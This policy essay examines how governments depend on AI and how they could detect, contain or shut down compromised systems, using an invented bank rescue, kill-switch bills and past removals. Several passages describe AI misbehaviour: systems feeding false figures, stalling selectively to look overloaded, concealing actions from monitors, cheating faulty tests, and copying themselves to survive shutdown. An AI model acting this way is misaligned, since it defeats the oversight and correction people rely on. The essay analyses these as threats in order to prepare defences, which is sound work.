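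The most detailed public record is the US government's inventory of its own AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total rose 105 percent in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 percent because it starts from a higher count for 2024.

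Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious effects. For more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed, agencies omitted some of the required information about how they manage the risks. The Social Security Administration has 17 uses, about half its total, that help deliver services or process benefits. The Justice Department has 170 that support law enforcement.

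OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department from the inventory and does not make agencies list ordinary commercial products one by one, so the chatbots that officials use for drafting and research mostly don't appear. The "principal basis" test also misses some of AI's influence on decisions. Between 2024 and 2025 agencies removed 32 uses from the highest risk category, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices, explaining in more than half of these cases that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An FBI agent may still decide which threats to investigate, but the software affects which ones the agent sees first.

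Governments have also begun to use AI to draft rules. In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 US Transportation Department employees that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reported. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, and an official said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, including the wording.

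Ministers and officials also use chatbots to think through policy. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, reports that the British justice ministry arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. Germany's digital minister told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts, although his ministry says he has not used one in his official capacity. Marsh also ran small tests on chatbots that nobody had tampered with, using the kind of prompts officials might write. Changing which politician a briefing was for could reverse the chatbot's assessment of the same evidence, even when the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer.

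Most of this is assistance, meaning that staff could still do the task in time without the AI. An office depends on AI if its staff could not. By this test, the British government did not depend on Redbox, a chatbot it built for officials. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was closing it down. Officials moved to Microsoft's and Google's chatbots, so this shows only that they could do without one chatbot.

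When time is short, agencies can come to depend on AI they could otherwise do without. A lawyer who can write a regulation in two months needs AI's 20-minute draft if a minister wants the regulation tomorrow. Agencies may also need outside help to find a fault, since contractors helped develop 72 percent of the fully deployed AI systems whose developers agencies disclosed.

### How a threat can weaken the response to it

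A government's AI systems can affect all three capacities in the essay on disempowerment spirals. Systems that produce forecasts and briefings affect reasoning, those that track votes or pass messages between departments affect coordination, and those that make payments affect implementation.

The essay's main claim is that a threat often damages the capacity needed to stop it. Suppose an AI system puts 10 errors a week into a ministry's records and staff can correct 12, so they keep up. If the errors also spoil the reports that staff use to find errors, they may correct only nine, leaving one a week uncorrected. Each uncorrected error makes the reports a little worse, so the backlog grows faster and faster. The ministry passes the critical threshold when its staff can no longer correct 10 errors a week, before there is any backlog to notice.

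According to the essay, damage to a government's ability to respond usually affects many kinds of emergency. HIV destroys the immune system, which makes otherwise minor infections fatal. Similarly, a government that can't trust its payment system during a bank rescue can't trust it for flood relief either.

The essay acknowledges that it has no tight argument for how much of the risk from AI follows this pattern. Threats can also strengthen later responses, as SARS did in Taiwan. But Taiwan knew it had suffered an epidemic, and a government is less likely to learn from damage it has not noticed.

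### An invented bank rescue

In this invented case, a large bank fails on a Monday. Twelve others are losing deposits and will collapse in 21 days (W = 21). The finance ministry uses AI from a single supplier to estimate the banks' losses, draft a rescue bill, predict how legislators will vote, and pay the banks. When the AI works, the estimate takes three days (R = 3), the draft takes three and the negotiations and vote take four (D = 7), and the payments take four (L = 4), for a total of 14 days.

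| Step | Days when the AI works | Extra days if it is off | Extra days to check for false figures | Extra days if it stalls and staff wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the losses | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Draft the bill | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Win the vote | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pay the banks | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole response | 14 | 20 in total | 21 in total | 22 in total |

Suppose first that the AI is off from the start. Everyone knows this, so staff use their fallbacks. Bank supervisors phone the twelve banks and add up the losses in a spreadsheet, which adds two days. Lawyers adapt an old rescue act by hand, which adds two more. Party managers call legislators to count votes, and payment clerks enter the twelve transfers themselves and confirm each by phone, with each of these two steps adding a day. The money arrives on day 20, just in time.

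Now suppose the AI keeps running but reports only a third of the banks' true losses. If nobody checks, the rescue finishes on day 14, and the banks run short again soon afterwards. The ministry then has about a week to find out why and pass a second law.

Different people could catch false information at each step:

- Examiners could recalculate the losses at three of the banks from the original loan records, which adds four days.
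- Two lawyers who have not used the AI could compare the bill with the minister's written instructions. They might find that its definition of a bank excludes one of the twelve. This adds a day.
- Party managers could ask legislators directly how they will vote, also adding a day. A false forecast could lead ministers to call a vote they will lose.
- Before sending any money, clerks could check each amount and account number by phone with the bank that is due to receive it. This adds another day.

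The four days for the examiners are a guess that falls between the one day American examiners needed in 1933 and the several weeks outsiders spent on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

If these checks run one after another, the whole response takes 21 days, which is too late. A government can fit in a lot of checking if the checks overlap. Here, the lawyers can write and check the bill, with the amount left blank, while the examiners work. The response then takes 17 days: three for the estimate, four for the draft and both checks, five for the vote and five for the payments.

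In the last version, the AI stalls only on the requests that matter most. It answers questions about healthy banks in minutes, but figures for the weakest bank arrive two days late. It then delays the clause that lets the government take over a bank, then the vote forecast, then the largest payments. Each delay looks like the result of an overloaded computer in a busy week. If staff wait, they lose eight days and finish on day 22.

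To catch this, staff could log when they made each request and when the answer came. Examiners would see that only the weakest bank's figures were slow, and lawyers would see that only one clause was missing. Party managers would notice forecasts arriving after the meetings that needed them, and the banks themselves would call about late payments. If staff wait half a day at each step before switching to the fallback, they lose two days waiting and six on the fallbacks, and still finish on day 22. If they instead abandon the AI for all four steps after the first missed deadline, they finish halfway through day 21, with half a day to spare.

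Ordinary computers are often slow in a crisis, so a false alarm under that rule would waste six and a half days. Still, the case suggests that a government that suspects the AI at one step should also suspect it at the next. The same supplier's AI does all four jobs, so a minister who compared its four reports might find that they agreed. A low estimate of the losses leads to a small rescue, the vote forecast shows that legislators would reject a larger one, and the payment system correctly reports that every bank received what the law allowed.

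### Whether officials would defer to the AI

The checks depend on people being willing to overrule a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

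On the easier images, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates that cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and the public about 18 percent. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, though some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

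This is fairly encouraging and suggests that training may help, although the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Some other experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants, have found no special deference to algorithms. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. A compromised system that had worked well for years would have the same advantage. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when it is sometimes poor.

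The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm, which is the more worrying mistake in a slow-building crisis. In another experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. That work is harder to fit in during an emergency, when everyone is already short of time.

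Distrust can be just as harmful. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected their computer system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Officials who discover one false figure may start to reject true ones, which would delay the rescue even if the rest of the system were sound.

### Whether AI could talk officials out of acting

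AI can be very persuasive in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

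The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People suspected honest partners of making things up nearly as often as dishonest ones. Keeping an AI's written briefings short might therefore protect a minister somewhat, although the AI could still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

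Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside such studies, even though any political campaign could use it.

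The effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again five to ten months later. Fading that slow would do more to protect an election months away than a decision a minister has to make within two weeks. Ministers may also be harder to persuade than volunteers in an online survey, because they have advisers and much more at stake.

Slanted evidence is probably a greater danger to an emergency response than skillful argument. In the invented rescue, the AI does not need to change anyone's opinions, because the minister wants to save the banks throughout and relies on a wrong figure for the cost. The persuasion studies are of little help here, because they measured what people favored, and few ministers have their own view of a bank's losses.

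### Whether faults would spread between AI agents

A government might use many AI agents that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads in such groups, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

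Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. That rose to 94 percent among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it.

Something similar could happen in a payment office. Suppose one agent gets a payment past an automated check by inventing a missing account number. Even if the payment is later blocked, other agents may see in the shared record that the invented number passed the check, and do the same.

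Vaid's results also suggest remedies. In one experiment with a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and two did after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. Replacing an agent with a fresh one that received only the first agent's written notes removed most of the tendency to cheat again on a new problem. A ministry could therefore restart its agents between the steps of a rescue and delete bad examples from their records.

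Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the fault all 84 times, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates could be quite different in a finance ministry. The agents were taking a shortcut to finish their work rather than trying to harm anyone. Agents that intended harm might ignore an honest teammate's warnings.

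### Meeting problems as they emerge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians formally make the decisions but ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials might need more AI to review the AI's work.

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, that gradual problems leave time to respond, and that people will understand them much better once they start to appear and will have powerful AI to help. He sees nothing wrong with leaving most decisions to well-aligned AI, and expects the people who hold formal power over the state to keep that power, with truthful AI to warn them of any danger. He therefore thinks the chance that everyone will be disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or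 a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In the invented rescue, a trustworthy AI would help greatly. It might recalculate the banks' losses from the loan records in hours, when the examiners needed four days. But Davidson makes an exception for severe misalignment, in which AI deliberately sabotages the work while pretending to be aligned. The false figures and selective delays fit that description if the AI is producing them on purpose. Davidson also accepts that it may be too late to respond by the time the risk of an AI takeover is apparent.

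So Davidson's reply answers the worry about slow drift better than the worry about compromised AI. It could still apply to compromised AI if the government had another AI it had good reason to trust. Davidson also imagines that, even with slow drift, people might come to prefer AI that plays down the danger and treat warnings from more truthful systems as attacks on their way of life. They would then be slow to recognize the danger even though accurate advice was available.

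### Telephones, paper and several suppliers

Compromised AI does not remove anyone's legal authority, so the minister can still sign an order and the legislature can still meet. Every check in the invented rescue used people, telephones or written records. Because AI can imitate voices, officials would need to call back on numbers they already held on paper, but this takes only minutes.

Such fallbacks work well when a few people have to make a few large decisions, but badly for payments to the public. Clerks can enter and confirm twelve bank transfers in a day, so a government that had lost confidence in its payment system could still rescue its banks quickly. But if it had to pay 10 million households, 1,000 clerks each handling 50 payments a day would need 200 days.

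Using several suppliers is another protection. Departments often have different ones already. In Britain, for example, the Cabinet Office is adopting Gemini while the justice ministry uses ChatGPT. But this helps catch errors only if two systems do the same task and somebody compares the results. Suppose each system gets 5 percent of important figures wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same figure only 0.25 percent of the time. If half of each system's errors come from a shared source, such as the same faulty bank data, that rises roughly tenfold, to about 2.6 percent. When the two systems disagree, a person still has to find out which is right.

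A second supplier is more useful against the stalling AI. Staff could send the late request to another system without deciding whether the delay was deliberate, and might lose an hour instead of two days. This is probably the cheapest protection in the whole case, provided the ministry has already set up the second system and given it access to the data.

### Whether a large majority could switch off a data center

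In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant questioned how much control people have to lose. The participant thought that even a supermajority of citizens in a liberal democracy could not reliably force a particular company to turn off a data center and stop running an AI model, and certainly not quickly, because the law protects companies as well as voters. On this view, wealthy companies could already resist the public before AI.

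Another participant disagreed, arguing that if a supermajority of Americans cared enough, members of Congress would have good reason to vote the same way and could probably pass a law, with or without the president. In this participant's view, when a large majority fails to get its way, it is mostly because some people have more power than others, which is different from humanity as a whole losing control. The first participant answered that this imbalance could come to favor AI, and that voters and politicians often want different things.

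The second participant is right that legislatures can act on such a demand, and Britain's steel act shows that a legislature can take powers over a single company in a day. The first participant is more convincing about speed, because the public has to agree before its representatives feel any pressure, and reaching agreement usually takes far longer than the vote. Even after the vote, somebody would have to make the company comply, and the government might discover that its own services ran in the same data center.

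## Ordering an AI system shut down or removed from government

A government that distrusts an AI model can order its own offices to stop using it, or order the developer to stop running it for everyone. In the United States, CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect software, as it did with SolarWinds' product in 2020. No federal law plainly lets an official shut down a private company's AI model. A president could try to stretch Section 706 of the Communications Act, an old law that lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. But a lawyer might hesitate to say that it covers data centers, as Hoover's attorney general hesitated about the bank holiday.

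### The House bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create this power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass the bill, and that OpenAI had named its own models as the source of the attack two days before the bill was introduced. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the bill, like the British regulations of 1939, was drafted before the event that drew attention to it.

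The bill would cover companies that offer a very large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

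- Someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The order could suspend a single account or shut the whole system down. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The bill sets no deadline in hours or days for these steps, only "as soon as practicable". CISA would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own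 data.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a hearing. That adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more from the model might lose less by paying than by obeying. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and few companies would openly defy a court.

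Concealment from a monitor is close to what a compromised government system might do, and this part of the definition requires no minimum damage. Under the damage test alone, a payment system that withheld $5 from each recipient would have to do so 20 million times to reach $100 million. But the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, so the deadline would never start if the company didn't discover the concealment.

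The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government's lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents loose on another company's servers are no longer in one. A company's lawyers would say that the incident was still part of some other kind of structured test. Arguing about this during an incident could waste days, though the question would be easy to settle in advance.

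Models that anyone can download are harder to shut down, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people run on their own computers. Lieu has said that the bill, as written, would not affect these models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*).

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, 126 days after its introduction. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which will give him more influence over the agenda when they take control of the House in January.

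### California's recommendations and Anthropic's draft

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill with a shutdown provision in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. The state published the result on 18 November, with advice from a panel of four experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies prepare and verify ways to shut down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

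The power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). It would do less about a fault that neither the company nor the state had noticed, but other recommendations address that problem. The state would license the auditors who test AI models, and might assign them to companies rather than let companies choose their own. A METR staff member had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the companies.

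Legislators still have to turn the recommendations into a bill, including rules on who signs a shutdown order and how a court reviews it. They could introduce the bill from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would allow the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it in October. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic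 promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

Going to court first need not take long, because a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side. The standard of proof would be a bigger obstacle. Officials who found a ministry's AI hiding its actions might be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent, because they would not yet know what it was hiding. The House bill would let them act on the concealment itself.

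| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | A listed incident that has already occurred outside testing | Secretary of homeland security | After the order | In committee in late November |
| California recommendations | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its model | The state | For legislators to settle | No bill yet in November |
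| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Before the order | Published in October, with changes promised |

California also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It already requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines of 72 hours in New York's law and two days in the European Union's voluntary code for the most serious damage to infrastructure.

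All these deadlines matter less than how soon the company notices the problem. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest known break-in by one of its models. If it had then taken the full 15 days to report it, the government would have heard after about 225 days. With a 48-hour limit, it would have heard after about 212 days, about 6 percent sooner.

### Why Britain refused

The British government rejected calls for a shutdown power in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) leads with the argument that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. A British minister cannot switch off a data center in Texas, and a law that appeared to solve the problem might give people false confidence.

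This is a good argument against relying on a British off switch for a dangerous foreign model, but a much weaker one against preparing for a compromised model in British government offices. Ministers do not need Washington's help to tell their own departments to stop using an American system, and a law could require suppliers to cut off particular British customers on request. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act might also cover a data center in Britain, but it would be better to establish how far they extend before an emergency.

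### Whether to grant the power in advance

Lieu argues for the bill on the grounds that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bank rescues of 2008 support him, since officials acted within days when they already had the power they needed but waited months to ask for powers they lacked. Writing the rules early also leaves time to look for harmful exemptions. If the rules were written later, the model they are meant to stop might help draft such exemptions.

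*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who would use it, because it names one official. Its trigger is less clear, because a system pursuing an unintended goal could be planning to take over a power station or offering customers refunds against company policy. The proportionality requirement would rule out a nationwide shutdown over refunds, but the secretary would initially judge what is proportionate.

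Deciding what to shut down is harder still, because one model may serve hospitals, banks, a tax agency and millions of private users. Shutting it down would stop whatever it was doing wrong, but it would also cause an outage for all of those customers at once. The bill tells CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes rules on how companies must be able to respond. It also tells CISA to consider having companies move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is easier to arrange than a backup system, but it may have the same fault as the new one. Objections like these are reasons to write a better law now, because if Congress waits for an emergency, officials will face the same three questions with less time to answer them.

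In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. In a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Britain's temporary terrorism law of 1974 shows how an emergency power can become permanent.

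Frazier's worry also fits the text of the House bill, which sets no expiry date for the law and no limit on how long a shutdown order can last. The secretary would only have to send Congress a report. Orders that lapsed after a week unless a court or Congress extended them could still be issued quickly, and would force the government to produce its evidence soon. A power to shut down a few large companies' models is much narrower than a power to impose curfews or detain people, but its misuse would still be serious, since an official could threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

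### Automatic breakers and stepwise escalation

Even if the law names the right official to order a shutdown, the order will come too late if the damage takes minutes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes two kinds of response, one for accidental loss of control and one for adversarial. In the accidental kind, the harm is unintended and comes from systems that interact too fast or depend on each other too closely. In the adversarial kind, a system works against the people trying to stop it.

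For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically when a measurement passes a limit and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges, for example, stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Nuclear reactors also shut down automatically when they exceed safe limits.

Gruetzemacher recommends escalation against an adversary, an idea that comes from nuclear strategy. Officials would take one deliberate step at a time, each requiring higher authorization than the last, and keep every step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The framework matches both kinds of response to three levels of severity.

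| Severity | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure needed | Automatic shutoffs, isolated environments, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1: serious limits needed | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Disconnecting networks, denying the system computing power |
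| 2: widespread shutdown needed | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Cutting off electricity and factories despite catastrophic side effects |

Turning everything back on can undo a shutdown, because an adversarial AI system might have left copies of itself on other people's devices, ready to restart when conditions return to normal. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralization, which ensures it cannot return.

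In a footnote, Gruetzemacher adds that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. R + D + L might then exceed W even if a minister signed an order the moment an adviser called. Only a mechanism set up beforehand could act in time. If the mechanism fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to leave the AI disconnected.

How readily a breaker should trip depends on the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of stopping the system for nothing and H the harm from letting a real incident continue until people decide. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

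p > c / (c + H).

If halting a benefits system for an afternoon costs $10 million and a real attack would do $490 million of damage before anyone intervened, an automatic breaker should trip even if only one alarm in 50 is real. If blacking out a region would cost $5 billion and the attack would do as much damage, the breaker should trip only when the alarm is more likely to be real than false. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion without the formula, and thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe shutdowns.

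Distinguishing accidents from adversaries helps with planning, but officials may not know which they face, just as Anthropic at first misjudged its models' break-ins. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, although these would probably take longest if the AI was concealing something. A circuit breaker also needs something to measure. It could stop a payment system that suddenly sent out twice the usual amount, but a system that diverted a little more each month would stay within the limit. Circuit breakers are therefore least suited to gradual dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher counts as a kind of accident.

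### What plans and exercises exist

China's general emergency system covers AI risks. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the risks to monitor and prevent. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines cover tampering with models and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Companies are supposed to prepare, monitor, respond and recover, the same four phases that Chinese law sets for natural disasters.

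The plan should reduce arguments about who is responsible. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped. Chinese rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and the guidelines are not binding. They also address the companies that supply AI more than the ministries that use it.

In June 2024 CISA held a four-hour exercise in Virginia in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through an AI security incident. After another exercise that September, it published a guide in January 2025 on how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily. Such exercises help people learn whom to call, but only turning off a benefits office's AI would test whether the office could work for a week without it.

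*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization with foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent, so at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises. Some governments may have secret plans, but these are of limited use to the clerks and suppliers who would have to carry them out.

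### Removing Kaspersky's software, 2017

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and officials feared that the Russian government could exploit this access, with or without the company's help. Kaspersky denied working with Russian intelligence.

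The order gave agencies 30 days to find the software and 60 days to plan its removal. They had to begin removing it at 90 days, unless the department told them otherwise. In November an official told Congress that about 15 percent of agencies had found some trace of the software. On 12 December, 90 days after the order, another official said nearly all agencies had finished.

This was good work, but the conditions were favorable. Most agencies had nothing to remove, and those that did could buy another antivirus program. The order also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which was much harder to find. Congress covered that code in a law signed the same December, which banned the government from using anything Kaspersky had developed even in part. The ban took effect on 1 October 2018, 383 days after the original order.

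Kaspersky challenged both the order and the law in court, but neither case delayed the removal. A federal judge dismissed both cases in May 2018, and an appeals court upheld the dismissals that November.

### Removing Claude, 2026

The order to stop using Anthropic's models arose from a dispute over contract terms, not from any suspicion of tampering. Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others that relied on it more heavily six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

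Some agencies switched within days. By 2 March the State Department was moving its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model. Staff could keep using the same chatbot while the department changed the model behind it.

Removing Claude was harder for the military because it was then the only leading AI model on the military's classified networks, where any replacement needs security approval. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran hours after the president's order. CBS News reported that an internal memo of 6 March gave military units 180 days to remove the company's products, with exemptions for critical work that had no alternative. Reuters found that some staff and contractors did not want to give Claude up, and that approving replacements could take months.

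Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the president's order and one version of the supply chain designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. Lin gave the government a week to appeal before the ruling took effect. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Together the rulings allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again and the Defense Department to keep excluding it. But later that month Axios reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using a newer Anthropic model.

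| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from the order |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | 27 February | 0 |
| State Department changes models | 2 March | 3 |
| Anthropic sues | 9 March | 10 |
| Judge blocks the order | 26 March | 27 |
| Appeals court leaves the other designation in force | 8 April | 40 |
| Six-month phase-out due to end | 27 August | 181 |

The case lends some support to Frazier's warning. Officials used a power meant for security threats against an American company during a dispute with it, and a judge found that this was probably unlawful. Anthropic would have had more to fear if the government had held a general power to shut down AI models. The case also shows that courts can respond within weeks. In a real emergency, though, complying with an order for 27 days might be all that was needed, or a mistaken order might do great harm in that time.

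The six-month transition is a less reliable guide to how long removal takes under pressure. Six months was how long officials thought they needed to stop using Claude without losing much. Nobody in charge thought that Claude was giving false answers, so the military could keep using it in the meantime. Commanders who believed that it was sabotaging their plans would presumably have stopped at once and accepted the disruption.

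### What makes removal slow

An agency has to find a product before it can remove it. Agencies were given 30 days to look for Kaspersky's software, even though it had a recognizable name. An AI model may sit inside a contractor's program under another company's brand, and the US government's inventory of its AI uses has too many gaps for officials to rely on it to find the model.

Having a replacement ready seems to matter even more. The State Department had one and needed days to switch, while the military had none approved for its classified networks and allowed itself six months. A ministry could shorten the switch by keeping a second model approved and connected. Staff are also likely to resist the change if the distrusted system has been useful and they have seen nothing wrong with it.

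A shutdown order to the developer would be quicker if the model runs in the developer's own data centers, because the company can stop answering requests within minutes. The developer can't do this for copies on a network it can't reach. In the 2026 case, Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch for Claude on the military's systems. This protected the military from its supplier, but also meant that only the military could turn those copies off. The House bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, but it doesn't specify how this applies to a copy on an isolated government network.

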